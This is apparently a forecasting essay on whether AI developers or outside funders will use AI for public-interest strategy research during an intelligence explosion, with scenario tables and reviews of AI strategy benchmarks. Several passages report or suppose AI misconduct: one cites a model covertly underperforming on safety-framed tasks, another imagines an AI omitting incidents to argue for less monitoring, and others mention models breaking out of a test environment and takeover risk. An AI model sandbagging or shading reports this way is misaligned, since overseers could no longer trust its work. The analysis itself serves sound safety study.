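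The most common reason for expecting secrecy was competitive advantage, which came up in 12 interviews. A company that sold access to its best AI researcher would speed up its rivals. Financial pressure to sell came up in 10 interviews. A startup founder argued that the companies need to raise another $20 billion every year and must show investors growing revenue, so holding a model back is expensive. One researcher at a leading company thought there were vast incentives to trade with the rest of the world, because the companies know so little about fields other than AI.

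Both sets of reasons favour uses other than public-interest strategy. Models kept inside the company will mostly do work the company values, while models on sale will mostly do what customers pay for, though outsiders could then at least buy strategy research. The conflict between commercial incentives and safety came up directly in only three interviews, but Field and colleagues didn't ask everyone about it, so the other researchers may have seen it too.

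Some evidence also supports the more hopeful view. Every participant at a leading company reported regular internal discussion of recursive improvement, and one was impressed that the company's leaders raised the worries themselves. Leaders who already think about an intelligence explosion are more likely to ask AI for advice on it.

I give all of this modest weight. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers and interviewed the 25 who agreed, ten of whom they found through professional connections and recommendations. A single author did the main coding of the transcripts. The interviews took place in the summer of 2025, before AI led any significant part of Anthropic's research.

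### From arguments to a probability range

A forecaster first needs to define the quantity to forecast. One workable choice is the share of AI research labour that goes to safety at the leading developer, averaged over the first six months of crunch time. Strategy needs its own forecast, and because it takes so little compute, a headcount works better than a percentage. The question could be whether the developer will put the equivalent of at least 1,000 full-time researchers on public-interest strategy during those six months, assuming its models are good enough to do the work.

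The next step is to split the future into a few scenarios, give each a probability, and make the two forecasts for each. The numbers below are illustrative judgements, and readers who disagree can substitute their own.

| Scenario | Probability | Safety share of AI research labour | Chance of 1,000 on public-interest strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open race, with no binding limits | 50% | 0.1–5% | 30% |
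| Caution after incidents, with each company acting alone | 35% | 5–20% | 55% |
| Coordinated or legally required slowdown | 15% | 20–50% | 85% |

The race gets half the probability because developers face competitive pressure and none has bound itself to a share. Its range runs from Cotra's forecast to a little under Anthropic's 6%. Caution gets 35% because of the pauses of 2026. Coordination gets 15% because OpenAI's proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits. Rules that fix developers' shares, which Gan (2026) models in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, would belong in the coordination row. Anthropic expects its figures to shift if developers coordinate on pace.

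If every doubling of the safety share is equally likely within each row, the middle forecast is 5%, with an 80% range from about 0.2% to 27%. Although this range is very wide, it implies that Cotra's 0.1% is near the bottom of what is plausible and that a safety share above half is very unlikely.

For strategy, multiplying the probability of each scenario by the chance in the last column and adding the results gives 15% + 19% + 13%, or about 47%. The total depends most on the 30% in the first row, which is also the hardest number to defend. Lowering it to 10% brings the total down to 37%, and raising it to 50% brings it up to 57%. A range of 35 to 60% is reasonable. The corresponding forecast for private strategy would be above 90% in every row. Neither forecast accounts for the possibility that AI is still bad at strategy during an intelligence explosion, which would lower both.

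A second and third set of figures from Anthropic would be the most informative evidence for updating these numbers. If the safety share of AI-run research fell while Claude was taking over more of the work, the race scenario would deserve more weight. Cotra wants developers to report how they split human labour, internal inference and fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) between safety and capabilities. Even one more company reporting this would help, because forecasters now have to guess whether Anthropic is typical.

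A new pledge should count for something only if it specifies the total, the period and who will check, which the old one did not. Withdrawn commitments count against a developer. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi relays the critic Nathan Calvin's charge that the latest version of Anthropic's safety policy abandons the company's commitments to slow down or stop unilaterally. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied with a list of costly choices the company had made for safety, including delaying its Mythos model. Such choices, whether for or against safety, are better evidence than policy documents.

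How developers use their compute during the next pause will be useful evidence. A developer that moves its idle agents to safety research is behaving as the second scenario predicts, but one that switches them to a slightly weaker model is still racing.

The clearest good sign for public-interest strategy would be a developer giving a named team its own budget of AI labour and letting it publish conclusions that hurt the company. I would raise the 30% considerably if such a team recommended a law its employer was lobbying against and still had its compute the following quarter.

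## Judging whether AI will be good at strategy in time

The 47% forecast for public-interest strategy assumes that the developer's models can do the work. A model that does most of a company's AI research might still be poor at strategy, because developers can train it for research far more easily than for strategy.

### Why skill at AI research may come first

Reasoning models got good at mathematics and coding through reinforcement learning, by attempting many problems whose answers a program could check. In Wiblin's interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), Ord argues that almost nothing else can be checked this way. An AI that learned to run a café by reinforcement learning would first have to run 100,000 unprofitable ones. Ord thinks this is why models are strong at some kinds of work and weak at others.

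In much of AI research, as in coding, people can quickly tell whether an idea works, but feedback on strategy research is slower and less clear. Suppose an AI system recommends that governments require companies to get a licence before automating their AI research. Passing the law might take two years. If nothing terrible happened in the five years after that, people still wouldn't know whether the licences were the reason. If governments rejected the idea, nobody would find out how it would have gone.

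*Can AI Do Strategy?*, the introduction to a 2026 special issue of the journal *Strategy Science*, describes the same problem in business, where the results of the most ambitious strategies can take years to appear. It predicts that AI will enter strategy where its performance is easiest to measure, rather than where the reasoning is deepest.

A faster AI still has to wait for real events to test its judgment. Checking a forecast of what a parliament will do in six months takes six months, half of the 12 months that Cotra guesses crunch time might last. Ord compares a newly built superintelligence, meaning an AI far smarter than people, to a brilliant graduate who has never lived through a business cycle or a serious conflict at work. Copies of an AI could pool their experience, but none of them could learn from events that haven't happened yet. Ord thinks the lag between superintelligence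 and competence in senior jobs could be anywhere from six months to 20 years, depending on the job.

### Cotra's unlucky ordering

In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Cotra considers an unlucky case where AI excels at AI research before it is good at much else. Capabilities would then rise quickly while AI was still of little use for strategy or most other protective work. She responds that people could direct such an AI to research how to make AI better at strategy and at the other work where it falls short.

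This is a good reply, but the AI researchers would face the same lack of feedback that caused the gap, so they would have to build a substitute. For example, they could collect thousands of past political decisions, hide the outcomes, and reward a model for predicting them. That works only if the outcomes aren't in the model's training data. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7 on questions from late 2025, and some of the answers seemed to be in its training data, which ran to January 2026. A developer that trained a new model every month would have only about a month of events to test each one on, unless it kept recent news out of the training data.

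Filling the gap would also take time. If it took the first four months of a 12-month crunch time, good strategic advice might arrive after the developer had decided whether to slow down. And the developer would have to want a better strategist enough to use compute to build one.

### Whether AI can choose research directions

In the unlucky ordering, AI automates AI research without much strategic judgement, and Ord doubts that it can. Writing code may not be what limits AI research, since researchers also decide which experiments to run, notice which conceptual problems matter, and occasionally invent something like connectionism, the idea of building intelligence from networks of simple units. Ord said in July 2026 that current systems hadn't shown these abilities. He thinks self-improving AI probably won't set off an intelligence explosion, though he finds one credible. His median date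 for AI powerful enough to take over the world, or at least double the rate of scientific progress, is 2038, and his 80% range runs from about three years to more than a century.

Newer models have come out since then, but some evidence suggests that their research judgement is still limited. *rTaste* (2026) had AI agents design early-stage experiments and forecast the results. It graded the forecasts by Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurs, 0 if it doesn't). Lower is better, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. The agents scored 0.192, clearly better than the 0.240 from base rates alone. But a model that saw only the original paper and the written plans did about as well as the agent that had done the reading and designed the experiment. *RAP* (2026) found that agents couldn't reliably tell when researchers'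 attention would shift to new topics. Neither result shows that an agent can't choose a good research programme, but both are consistent with Ord's doubts.

The implications for strategy depend on how much AI progress needs that judgement. If it needs a lot, AI research will depend on people until models acquire some judgement themselves. A model that can tell which research question matters may be close to being able to tell which policy question matters, so the intelligence explosion would come later, when models were better at strategy. It would be worse if AI progress is mostly hill climbing, a long series of small, measurable improvements, which Ord accepts that current models may manage. A company could then have an intelligence explosion while its models were still bad at strategy.

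### Which research areas speed up first

*Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* forecasts the order in which areas of research will reach a tenfold speedup, doing in one year what would take ten with today's tools. Its author scored five safety areas and five capability areas from 1 to 10 on seven factors, where a higher score means AI can speed up the area more easily. The final scores combine the author's judgements with ratings from Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT, in a ratio of 5 to 3.

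The table below averages those scores for each group of areas. The last column shows how much each factor adds to or subtracts from capability research's overall lead.

| Factor | Weight | Safety average | Capability average | Effect on capability lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, quick feedback | 2.5 | 3.4 | 7.5 | +1.18 |
| Labour, rather than compute, limits progress | 2.5 | 8.1 | 4.5 | −1.05 |
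| Routine engineering rather than new insight | 1.5 | 4.9 | 7.1 | +0.38 |
| Short tasks | 1.0 | 5.5 | 5.6 | +0.01 |
| Companies' incentive to automate | 0.5 | 4.0 | 9.1 | +0.30 |
| Low risk of sabotage by AI | 0.4 | 1.2 | 8.6 | +0.34 |
| Plenty of data to train on | 0.2 | 3.3 | 6.8 | +0.08 |

Capability research scores 6.45 overall and safety research 5.21, so the author expects most capability areas to reach a tenfold speedup first. Agent scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and carry out long tasks, scores highest at 7.35, and alignment theory scores lowest at 4.04. Research on pretraining algorithms is the exception among capability areas. It needs so much compute that it scores only 5.37, below three of the five safety areas.

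The order in which fields speed up matters because the faster field gets further ahead each year. In the post's bad scenario, capability research speeds up tenfold in 2030, but alignment research doesn't until 2032. Over those two years, capability research would do as much work as it would in 20 years at today's pace, while alignment research might do only a little more than two years' worth.

The author spent about a week on this and asks readers to take it lightly. That caution is warranted because the result depends on two large effects that nearly cancel. Better feedback adds 1.18 points to capability research's lead, and its need for compute subtracts 1.05. Doubling the weight of the compute factor would shrink the lead from 1.24 points to 0.14. A higher weight is plausible because compute would probably hold research back more during an intelligence explosion than it does now, though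 the extra AI labour might design better experiments and get more out of each chip. The result is less sensitive to the fear that AI systems will sabotage safety work, since capability research would still lead by 0.94 without that factor.

One commenter disputed the scores for task length, arguing that once models can do tasks that take weeks, capability researchers will need weeks-long tests to tell whether a new model is better, while many alignment experiments can keep using tasks that take minutes or hours. If this is right, testing will start to slow capability research just as models become good enough to do that research.

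Strategy research isn't one of the ten areas, but alignment theory is the closest match, since progress in both is hard to verify and depends on new ideas. Alignment theory comes last despite scoring a perfect 10 for needing little compute, which is a bad sign for strategy. But some strategy work is routine, such as comparing every country's rules on AI or checking a draft treaty for loopholes, and AI should speed that up much sooner than it improves judgement about which treaty to propose.

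### Tests of AI at strategy

Researchers have begun to test AI directly on strategic tasks, mostly in business and forecasting. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) describes a test from the autumn of 2025 that used 30 American technology projects raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. AI models read anonymous summaries of about 500 words and predicted which project in each pair would raise more. Fundraising was still under way, so no model could have seen the answers. Together, 346 managers made the same comparisons, and three investors with MBA training each ranked all 30 projects on camera, without AI or a search engine.

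The ranking by the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a correlation of 0.74 with the real one (1 would be perfect and 0 no better than chance). It put about 79% of pairs of projects in the right order. The best investor's ranking had a correlation of 0.45, and the managers' combined ranking had 0.19. Gemini's lead over the managers is very unlikely to be luck, but its lead over the best investor is less certain (p = 0.063). Gemini was also picked out afterwards as the best of about 20 models, which exaggerates how good it is. But when Csaszar and colleagues repeated the test with the models on 26 more projects, Gemini and the GPT-5 models were again among the strongest.

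The managers look much better on another measure. The five projects they ranked highest raised 85% as much as the five that raised the most, while the best investor's top five raised only 50% as much. Most of the managers' mistakes seem to have involved projects that raised little money. Similarly, in strategy research, putting ten minor questions in the wrong order matters less than missing the one that turns out to be critical.

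The tournament also offers evidence on whether strategic skill will arrive along with coding skill. Among the 19 models, those that did well on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very hard expert questions, tended to predict the projects better. Scores on a coding test had no statistically reliable relationship with how well the models predicted. The sample is small, but it doesn't support the hope that training a model to code better will also improve its foresight.

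Predicting which gadget will raise more money is still very different from strategy research. Each model got a neat summary, the result came within weeks, and no opponent could respond to the prediction. Someone studying how to limit automated AI research has to work out how companies and rival governments would react to several untried limits.

The business simulation in *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?* (Allen and McDonald, 2026) is a bit closer, because the model can't undo its earlier decisions. Allen and McDonald tested 34 models on Back Bay Battery, a widely used business exercise. In each round, the model divides its investment between a profitable core business and a new technology that may pay off later. According to the project's page, *BBB Benchmark*, the researchers masked identifying terms so that models couldn't recognise the exercise from their training data.

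Csaszar and colleagues cite this study as evidence that models outperform human decision-makers in simple simulations. *Can AI Do Strategy?* reports that the study found impressive gains overall, but also that the most advanced models had become worse at managing strategic uncertainty. If that is right, a model's overall score can improve while it gets worse at a skill that strategy research badly needs. The simulation also leaves out politics, ethics and rivals who respond to the player's moves, and its designers decided in advance how well each choice would turn out. In an intelligence explosion, nobody will know that in advance, and rivals' responses will matter a great deal.

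The study by Liptay and colleagues at the forecasting company FutureSearch comes closest to the subject matter of AI governance. They gave AI agents 1,417 questions from October 2025, mostly about regulation, government policy, courts, markets and diplomacy. The researchers already knew the outcomes, but the agents could search only a saved copy of web pages from that time. The most accurate agent, which used Claude Opus 4.6, had a Brier score of 0.131. Expert human forecasters examined 130 of its worst forecasts and found significant strategic errors in 24. The main errors were misjudging what political and business leaders wanted, whether they would do what they had said, and how institutions work.

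One question was whether Brazil's Chamber of Deputies would pass a recycling and waste bill by the end of the year. The Chamber had repeatedly scheduled votes without holding them, so the agent gave passage a 30% chance. The agent made 17 searches about bill numbers and procedure, but never looked into why the government might suddenly want the bill. Brazil was about to host COP30, the United Nations climate summit, and the Chamber passed the bill 12 days before the summit opened. In a second run, the agent came across COP30 but still went no higher than 35%.

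Liptay and colleagues chose the 130 forecasts because they were bad, so the 24 errors don't imply that the agent reasons badly 18% of the time. The experts thought that even most of these forecasts were of high quality. The review may also have missed errors, since nobody examined the successful forecasts and an agent can reach the right answer for the wrong reason. Newer models have overtaken the one tested, and FutureSearch has since built a larger test with 1,907 questions, described on Epoch AI's *BTF-3* page.

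Cotra's reply has some support here. FutureSearch built a better forecaster out of existing methods, such as averaging several runs and correcting for known biases. On the questions both systems answered, it scored 0.119 against the Opus agent's 0.130. Its written reasoning was also far more likely to prominently discuss how the forecast might be wrong. This suggests that people can fix some strategic weaknesses without waiting for a new model, although Liptay and colleagues warn that they may have fitted the system too closely to these questions.

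Even a perfect score on this test would leave most of strategy research untested. The agents predicted what would happen, but a strategist also needs to know what would happen if people acted differently. Liptay and colleagues want to add such conditional questions to a later test and expect them to be significantly harder. *Can AI Do Strategy?* ranks prediction as the lowest of four levels. The next three, in ascending order, are estimating the effects of familiar actions, working out what would happen if a firm tried something it had never done, and inventing an entirely new way of approaching the problem. An international agreement to limit automated AI research would belong on one of the top two levels.

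Ord gives a good example of that kind of thinking. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted to cut their numbers of nuclear-capable bombers, but each needed proof that the other had done it. Eventually someone suggested sawing the planes in half and leaving the pieces on the runway, where the other side's spy planes could see them. A model could be excellent at forecasting and still never come up with a solution like this.

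AI may be more useful for finding precedents like this one than for judging them. *Can AI Do Strategy?* summarises an experiment by Sen, Workiewicz and Puranam that compared how well people and eight models matched analogies to business problems. People often overlooked good analogies but rarely used bad ones, while the models missed few good ones but added many that didn't fit. A researcher could ask a model for 50 historical parallels to an AI treaty, then discard the ones that don't fit, perhaps 40 of them.

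On this evidence, AI will probably be useful for parts of strategy research well before crunch time. The chance that it can do most of what a good human strategy researcher does by the first six months of crunch time is lower, and 70% is a reasonable guess. General reasoning is improving quickly and developers can fix some of the weaknesses, but no test yet shows that AI is good at judging policies that nobody has tried. Multiplying the 47% by 70% lowers the forecast for public-interest strategy to about 33%. Someone who takes the unlucky ordering more seriously might use 50%, which would lower the forecast to about 24%.

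### Trusting the advice

People must also be able to tell good strategic advice from bad. Ord finds current models helpful, but expects at least one blatant error in every hour of conversation, and others that only a specialist would catch. He thinks models produce whatever their user will find convincing, like someone writing a persuasive essay. They have become better at avoiding mistakes that people can detect, but this may mean their answers are getting vaguer rather than more accurate. The problem is especially bad for strategy. If a developer trains a model on people's ratings of its policy reports, and the raters can't tell which policies would work, the model will learn to write reports that raters like.

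Another case from Liptay and colleagues shows how hard such errors can be to spot. The Opus agent gave a 72% chance that Nigerian university lecturers would start a new strike, largely because their union's president had said there would be "no going back" in the next phase. At the same press conference, the president had also said that the union would meet again before deciding. The agent noted this during its research but left it out of its final explanation. No qualifying strike took place. To find the omission, someone had to go back through the agent's research notes, which isn't practical for thousands of reports.

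Asking a second model helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. In the Kickstarter tournament, most of the GPT-5 models' rankings correlated with one another at 0.80 or more, so their agreement added little evidence. In the FutureSearch test, however, the average of four agents' forecasts scored 0.125, slightly better than the best single agent.

The problem is worse if the model has aims of its own. Suppose a government asks an AI system how closely companies should monitor their AI agents, and the system would prefer less monitoring. It could write a report that contains only true sentences but describes the costs of monitoring in detail and leaves out two serious incidents. A reader who found the omission could not easily tell whether it was deliberate.

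A model's performance can vary with the stated purpose of the work. OpenAI gave its GPT-6 Astra model coding tasks that were matched except for whether they were presented as safety research or capability research. The model completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety version and about 16% in the capability version, according to the OpenAI report quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. OpenAI could measure this gap because it had a hidden list of what a good solution should contain, but nobody has such a list for a report on how to govern an intelligence explosion.

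Cotra describes the resulting dilemma for AI safety work in general. If people check everything the AI produces, they slow the work down, and if they don't, they may give the AI the power to take over. In strategy, AI could write reports much faster than people could check them. Suppose a developer assigns 1,000 AI researchers to public-interest strategy and each writes one report a day. Twenty human experts who each need a week to check a report would take about a year to check the first day's work.

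## Attention and access outside the AI companies

A university, a government or a foundation could pay for public-interest strategy research even if no developer did. It would have to take an interest early enough and get access to models good enough for the work. Interest grew quickly in 2026, but for part of the summer most people outside the AI companies couldn't use some of the best models at any price.

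### A year of growing attention

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking ability. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, traces President Trump's executive order of 2 June to that announcement. The order told agencies to build a framework for companies to voluntarily show the government their most advanced models before release. In July, around the time the public learned that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi stresses that they wanted the means to slow down later and weren't asking for a slowdown now.

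The Los Angeles Times reported that by September several industry leaders had joined a call for slower AI development. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) describes the "Super Intelligence Force", a federal task force that Trump announced in October. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin ranked AI as maybe the fourth or fifth biggest reason for the voter backlash that gave Democrats both houses of Congress in November. About 67% of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly, and 2% think it is advancing too slowly.

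The paper by Chan and colleagues came out in late September. Thirteen of its 22 authors list a university and four list an AI company, though RMF24's *Na taką samodzielność AI pozwolić nie możemy. Eksperci ostrzegają* notes that they did not sign on behalf of their employers. They want policymakers to find out how far companies have automated AI research, develop ways to steer and constrain an intelligence explosion, and prepare society for the effects. They argue that this work should start now because an intelligence explosion would move faster than normal policymaking. Some legal and institutional safeguards take years to set up, so governments would have to design measures beforehand and activate them as evidence came in.

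California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both require some transparency from developers, but Chan and colleagues judge that current reporting rules either don't adequately cover AI research inside the companies or don't specify which indicators to report. The two laws are also some evidence against the idea that attention follows visible capability, since they date from September and December 2025, before Mythos and the break-in.

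Mythos is the best evidence that capability alone can draw attention, because the model's abilities were enough to get a response from the White House. From July onwards, it's hard to separate the effects of capability and incidents. For example, it's unclear whether company leaders would have called for a slowdown in September if OpenAI's models had been just as capable but had stayed in their test environment. This matters for crunch time because, if incidents drive attention, a developer whose very powerful models cause no visible trouble might attract little of it, especially if it keeps the models secret.

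Cotra told 80,000 Hours that rumours at San Francisco parties can't change policy in Washington, London or Brussels. A warning about an intelligence explosion would have to start a society-wide conversation, as the COVID warnings did, in which well-known sceptics could look at the data and change their minds. Cotra doubts that a government office of 10 or even 50 people could interpret the evidence fast enough on its own.

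### Long-range questions and the incident of the week

More attention helps strategy research only if some of it goes to questions that will still matter during an intelligence explosion. Much of the government's attention in 2026 went to particular models and companies. Axios' *AI+ Government* called the result a "shadow AI policy", made case by case without clear rules. Saif Khan, a former Biden administration adviser quoted by PYMNTS, complained that officials had done no preparatory work and hired none of the experts needed to review models. A government working this way can produce little strategy despite paying a lot of attention to AI.

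The Super Intelligence Force has a broader task. According to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*, it has 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on the role of the federal government. Its leader, Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, is a lawyer and former financial regulator. The other three heads run the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's research and engineering, and the federal personnel office, according to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force*, which also reports that Trump hasn't said what powers the task force will have. Clayton has told the *Wall Street Journal* that "the risk of not being first is high". The task force seems to be starting from the assumption that the United States should race, though whether it should is one of the biggest questions in AI strategy.

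Congress may be more open-minded, but the measures Wiblin thinks could pass soon mostly address problems people can already see, such as stopping China from stealing model weights (the files that contain a trained model), enforcing chip export controls, and perhaps requiring companies to report incidents. These are probably good ideas, but none would help a court decide what to do when AI systems carry out most of the government's work.

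Incidents can also draw people to longer-range questions. At an event, according to LawAI, Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI said that the issues had gone from theoretical to urgent within weeks, and asked for government response capabilities to be in place before the next major incident. The employees' letter led the Institute for Progress, a think tank, to work out what "pacing" could mean in practice. Under its proposal, the government would set thresholds at which automated AI research becomes dangerous, and a company that crossed one would get incentives to move resources into safer research or into spreading the benefits of existing AI.

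The institute's staff aren't sure that pacing would do more good than harm, so in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues mainly recommended steps that would have little downside or bring clear benefits even if automated research turned out to be harmless. They also worry that a political backlash could produce badly reasoned rules, such as broad bans on new data centres. This is a good reason to count attention and strategy research separately, since an angry public could get a law passed before anyone had worked out what it should do.

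Other outsiders took up long-range questions. RAND funded the study of self-improving AI by Sarma and colleagues with its own money. In November, Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, gave three public lectures on how AI might take over and how to prevent it. In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, he puts the chance of a takeover at roughly 50% if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can.

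But most of the people doing this work were already doing it. Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, two of Chan's co-authors, published on the intelligence explosion in 2025, the same year as the Georgetown workshop that Toner and colleagues wrote up. Public attention may have given existing researchers a bigger audience without adding many new ones. Even Chan and colleagues spend more time listing what governments should consider than working out the answers. For example, they say that countries should clarify whether and how they would deter a rival from scaling up automated AI research, a question that still needs research.

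There are no good data on how much the field has grown. A useful count would show how many people outside the companies work on strategy each year, who pays them, and how much of their work concerns events that would matter in five years' time. The opinion polls cover the speed of AI and safety rules, so they provide very little evidence of demand for long-range research. Most of the evidence from 2026 is American, and it is too recent to show whether the interest will last.

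Slow growth would be a problem because some ideas need years to become familiar. Cotra gives the example of a treaty between the United States and China to slow AI down and use the freed compute for protective work. If nobody has heard of such a treaty before crunch time, officials may not think to ask their AI systems to draft one.

### What it would cost to buy strategy research

An interested outsider could buy AI labour instead of hiring people. At the time of the interview, more than 80% of the grant money at Open Philanthropy, where Cotra worked, went to human salaries. Cotra expected that in a few years most of it might go to AI systems doing similar work. Governments face more obstacles to adopting AI, including red tape. Cotra worried that regulators would fall far behind the companies they regulate in using AI.

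At 2026 prices the cost is low. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* gives the price of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as $30 per million output tokens, so the 500,000 tokens that Chan and colleagues allow for a researcher's working day would cost at most $15. The equivalent of 1,000 researchers working 250 days would cost $3.75 million. Failed attempts and repeated work could easily multiply that, and a model may use its 500,000 tokens without producing anything useful to a strategy researcher. A medium-sized foundation could still afford it.

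Cotra thinks the price could rise steeply during crunch time, because developers will charge at least what the compute is worth to them for further training. If prices rose tenfold, the 1,000 researchers would cost $37.5 million a year, which a large foundation could still pay, particularly if it had hedged by investing in chip companies. If prices rose a thousandfold, they would cost $3.75 billion a year, which only governments and a few very rich donors could pay.

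Money wouldn't buy access to the best model if the leading company refused to sell it. In Cotra's account, a company far ahead of its rivals could keep its best model secret and release one just good enough to beat their products. It would give up some profit to keep its methods to itself, and its investors might not object if they didn't know.

Cotra nevertheless expects outsiders to be able to buy good models when crunch time begins. The leading companies have few lasting advantages over one another, so a company that held back its best model would lose customers to a rival only a month behind. This follows from simple economics and is roughly what has happened in recent years.

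The gap between the companies' capabilities could then grow even if the leader stayed the same number of months ahead. Chan and colleagues' calculation starts with software quality doubling every 4.5 months, a pace at which a one-month lead makes the leader's software about 17% better. If the doubling time stayed constant, so would that advantage. But in their calculation it falls to a month after about 15 months, and a one-month lead then makes the leader's software twice as good. So a leader that had strong reason to sell at the start of crunch time might have much less reason a year later, when its rivals' products were no longer close substitutes.

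If the companies stopped selling access to their models, outsiders could use open-weight models, which lag by about four months. That lag is tolerable at today's pace, but once quality was doubling every month, it would mean a sixteenfold difference in quality.

### The restrictions of June 2026

On 12 June the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order came without details of the security concern. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* links the order to reports that Amazon researchers had found a way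 around Fable 5's safeguards against hacking. Fable 5 came back on 1 July, while Mythos 5 remained available only to approved US organisations.

OpenAI had planned an open launch for GPT-5.6 on 26 June. At the government's request, it instead began with around 20 partners, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The government had to approve each customer. OpenAI objected that this kind of process shouldn't become "the long-term default". The administration cleared a broad release on about 8 July.

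Cotra was right that the companies would want to sell. OpenAI wanted a wide launch, Anthropic had already put Fable 5 on general sale, and GPT-5.6 was priced low enough for ordinary customers. Government intervention, which isn't one of Cotra's two obstacles, stopped the sales. Mythos is more complicated because Anthropic had limited it to selected partners before the order. Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law* attributes that limit to fear of misuse rather than a wish to protect a lead, but the reason made no difference to a strategy researcher without access.

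During crunch time, with research moving at ten times its present speed, the same nineteen-day interruption would set outsiders back by about six months of progress at today's pace. An order against foreign nationals would be particularly bad for strategy research, much of which is done outside the United States. Chan's co-authors, for instance, include researchers at Cambridge, Oxford and Toronto.

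The administration finished its framework for new models in early August and kept it secret. Conner (2026) asks in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covers and whether it stops companies from sharing them with other governments. In the earlier Center for American Progress article, Conner imagined the administration giving the Republican Party early access to a model and denying it to the Democrats. Strategy researchers could also be denied access for political reasons. For example, a think tank studying how to limit a president's power over AI might need that president's officials to approve its access to the best model. Nobody has shown that officials have refused a researcher for such a reason, but outsiders can't check while the selection criteria remain unpublished. De Mooy (2026) suggests in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that the government publish the thresholds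 that trigger a review and keep the tests themselves secret, as export rules long did for encryption.

None of this yet tests Cotra's prediction of a growing gap between the models companies sell and those they keep internal. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, the models OpenAI was testing at the time of the Hugging Face break-in included one more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol. This is weak evidence of secrecy, because companies routinely test better models than the ones they sell. Cotra proposes that developers publish their highest internal benchmark scores every three months, whether or not they have released anything, which would let outsiders see whether the gap was widening.

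Outsiders have roughly a 32% chance of running the equivalent of 1,000 full-time researchers on public-interest strategy during the first six months of crunch time. This combines an 80% chance of adequate access, which seems reasonable given the competition among sellers and the open-weight fallback, with perhaps a 40% chance that a funder would then pay for the work in time. Funders could afford it, but an Open Philanthropy grant can pass through as many as four layers of approval, and Cotra doesn't know what process could handle a billion-dollar decision. The forecast doesn't account for the 30% chance that the models aren't good enough.

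If their models are capable of this research, developers have a 47% chance of doing it. If outside groups' chance of doing it is independent of the developers', there is a 64% chance that at least one group would do the research with capable models. Allowing for the possibility that the models are too weak lowers this to 45%, compared with 33% for developers alone. The true gain is probably smaller, because a race that led developers to neglect strategy would also give them reasons to stop selling their best models.

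## Deciding which strategy questions can wait

Based on the estimates so far, capable AI has roughly a 45% chance of doing the work of 1,000 public-interest strategy researchers in the first six months of crunch time. It therefore makes sense to leave some questions to AI, but if people leave the wrong ones, those questions may not be answered in time.

### When work is worth most

Ord examined a general version of this problem in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (July 2014). He asked how the value of work on existential risks, which could kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's future, depends on when people do it. Nearsightedness is a reason to wait, while course setting, self-improvement, growth and serial depth are reasons to start early.

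Nearsightedness is the difficulty of seeing distant threats clearly. Ord imagines a researcher who spends ten years trying to make self-improving AI safe. She may then find that AI wasn't the largest risk, that policy work would have done more good, or that mainstream AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway. She would have wasted less effort by starting later, when she could see what was needed.

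Course setting means working out whether a group is heading in the right direction. A charity that is training specialists for the wrong risk wastes less effort if it learns this in the first year than in the ninth. Self-improvement gives a person or an organisation a lasting benefit, such as a degree or better management, which gets more years of use if acquired early. Growth means using work now to get more work done later. Ord thought an hour spent early on recruiting people to a cause could well produce a hundred hours of later work, though a movement that grew too fast might lose its values or collapse.

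Serial depth is the number of steps that must be done one after another. If a research problem needs five steps that each take a year, hiring five times as many people in the final year won't make up for a late start. Ord was least certain about this consideration, because examples from business suggested lead times of a couple of years at most.

Ord thought that research on a specific risk in 2014 could easily be worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later, while early work on growth or direction could be worth ten times as much as later work. Early research on a specific risk still made sense if it also helped with growth or direction, for example by showing whether the risk was real or by making the subject respectable enough for academics to work on it.

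This advice assumed a long wait. Ord cited a survey of 174 experts whose median date for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, which put most of the risk at least 25 years away. With perhaps five years left, growth has much less time to produce results. An investment that doubles in 25 years gains only about 15% in five. Nearsightedness is also a smaller problem, since people can see a threat more clearly when it is five years away. A two-year lead time takes up much of the remaining time. These changes make direct research look better than it did in 2014.

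It is unclear whether people followed the advice. When a forum featured the Global Priorities Project's version of the essay again 12 years after publication, one reader replied that the movement still lacked the talent and power that big problems demand. The main change since then is the prospect of AI labour, which has made better tools the main reason to wait. In 2014 Ord mentioned them in passing, as one of several reasons why later work might be easier.

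### The argument for leaving questions to AI

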